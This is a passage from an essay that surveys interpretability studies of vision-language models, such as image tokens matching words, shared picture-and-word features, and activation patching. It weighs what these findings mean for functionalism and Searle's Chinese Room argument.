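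GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words closest to each token fitted the part of the picture that the token came from. Across 15 vision-language models, it found a fitting word for 68 percent of the tokens, compared with 32 and 24 percent for two earlier methods that compare tokens with isolated words. The standard was generous, since one word out of five was enough and it could name something elsewhere in the picture. But GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with those of human raters.

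For nine of the 15 models, the researchers trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, leaving the text-trained language model unchanged. Most image tokens still matched suitable words in these language models, including tokens from an encoder trained without captions. This fits the evidence that separately trained language and vision models arrange concepts in partly similar ways.

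Image tokens also encode things that are hard to express in a single word. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) looks for patterns that respond to particular objects and positions in the image, without comparing the patterns to words. The share of patterns that respond to objects decreases from the early to the middle layers. In Qwen models, patterns that respond to position become much more common in the deeper layers. An image token can therefore carry some information about where something is as well as what it is.

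### The same feature for a picture and its name

A person who knows what dogs are can recognise one in a photograph and understand the word "dog". If a model had unrelated states for pictures of dogs and for the word, its descriptions would look more like translation between two lists. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gives examples from LLaVA-1.5 of features that respond to both, but does not measure how common they are.

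*Through the LENS* (2026) groups a model's internal lists of numbers into clusters, finds some that contain both image patches and words for the same concept, and tests whether the clusters affect the model's output. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to describe a plain grey image while they moved its image tokens towards the centre of a cluster. At an early layer of LLaVA, clusters of mostly words shifted the description towards their concept about as strongly as clusters of mostly image patches. Clusters of image patches also influenced the model when applied to its words, though less strongly.

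*SAVERA* (2026) summarises a related experiment by Pach and colleagues, who changed features inside the image encoder and found that this could alter what the language model wrote.

Supporters of the systems reply could previously say only that the whole system understands. These features let them point to a particular state that responds to dogs in photographs, responds to the word "dog", and changes the model's description when somebody alters it. For a functionalist, a state with that role is at least part of a concept of a dog. The same experiment also shows that the state need not match the picture, because the model describes something that a grey image does not contain. Surgeons can likewise make a patient see things that are not there by stimulating the visual part of the brain.

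### From the picture to the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell also traced how the picture affects the choice between "eagle" and "parrot". Before a model outputs a word, it calculates a score for each candidate, and the difference between the scores shows which answer it prefers and by how much:

margin = score(eagle) − score(parrot)

Turning the picture grey usually lowers the margin. The researchers ran each model on the colour picture and replaced some of its internal numbers at one group of layers with those from its run on the grey picture. If the margin fell as much as it had for the grey picture, the replaced numbers contained the evidence for the eagle. That evidence was in the image tokens in the early layers. In all 11 open models, it had moved to the position where the model produces its answer by 53 to 74 percent of the way through the layers.

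The seven-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 attention heads, units that work in parallel. Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 that contributed most to the answer matching the picture and replaced their output with its average. In seven of the eight types of model, 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the picture now followed expectation. Removing 20 other heads at random changed at most 6.5 percent. Strengthening the 20 chosen heads threefold restored the picture's answer in only 12 to 33 percent of the cases where expectation had won, so it is easier to stop a model from using a picture than to make it use one.

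Evidence from the picture took the same route through these models when the picture showed what they would have predicted without it, so the picture contributes to their unsurprising answers too. Tests of the answers alone cannot show this for ordinary photographs, because a model would give the same answer whether it used the picture or guessed.

Alzahrani and colleagues found something similar with miscounted legs and ears. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35 percent more attention to the parts it had to count when it counted correctly than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing this attention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, using the best settings for each. The gain suggests that some errors occur because the model underuses evidence it already has, but it is too small to explain most of them.

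### Comparing models with brains

Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They repeatedly gave a model three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects to work out how similarly each model treats the objects. The similarities resembled those from people and could be summed up in 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret. They also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. The match was not exact, and a text-only model showed much of the same structure, so that shared structure does not depend on having seen pictures.

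A brain study offers a closer parallel to the features that respond to both a picture and its name. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single cells in patients who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Many people would take this as a sign that the cell is involved in the patient's knowledge of who Berry is.

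Both comparisons support functionalism. If a model's states relate to one another, and to pictures and words, much as a person's do, a functionalist has reason to give them similar names.

### Why Searle could accept all of this

Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so whether a model counts legs correctly is not evidence for or against his argument. The tests on missing and altered pictures show only which abilities a particular model has.

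Searle could also accept everything researchers have found inside the models. An operator who worked through LLaVA's computations by hand would have the same numbers on his scratch paper. If a researcher strengthened the dog feature there, the operator would hand out Chinese characters describing a dog without knowing what they meant. The same would happen if someone inserted the concept of ships.

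A supporter of the systems reply would not expect the operator to know. In 1980 Searle complained that his opponents' only reasons for saying the system understood were its good answers and its program. The dog feature gives them a better reason, because it shows how the system produces those answers. Searle could reply that the program always had some internal structure, and that finding it does not show the structure is enough for understanding.

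Searle could add that the researcher supplies the word "dog", just as the bored operator could treat his characters as chess moves. But this is less convincing than it was for the characters alone, because someone who read the dog feature as a chess move could not explain why it responds to photographs of dogs, or predict how the description changes when somebody strengthens the feature. The experiments rule out most alternative readings of what the feature does. Searle, however, holds that behaving in the right way is not enough to make a state about dogs.

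Searle would treat the Halle Berry cell differently from the dog feature, even if the two played the same role. Researchers already know that the patient can think about Halle Berry, so the cell helps explain how her brain does it. They don't know beforehand whether LLaVA can think about dogs, and in his view, finding out how it produces the word "dog" does not show that it can.
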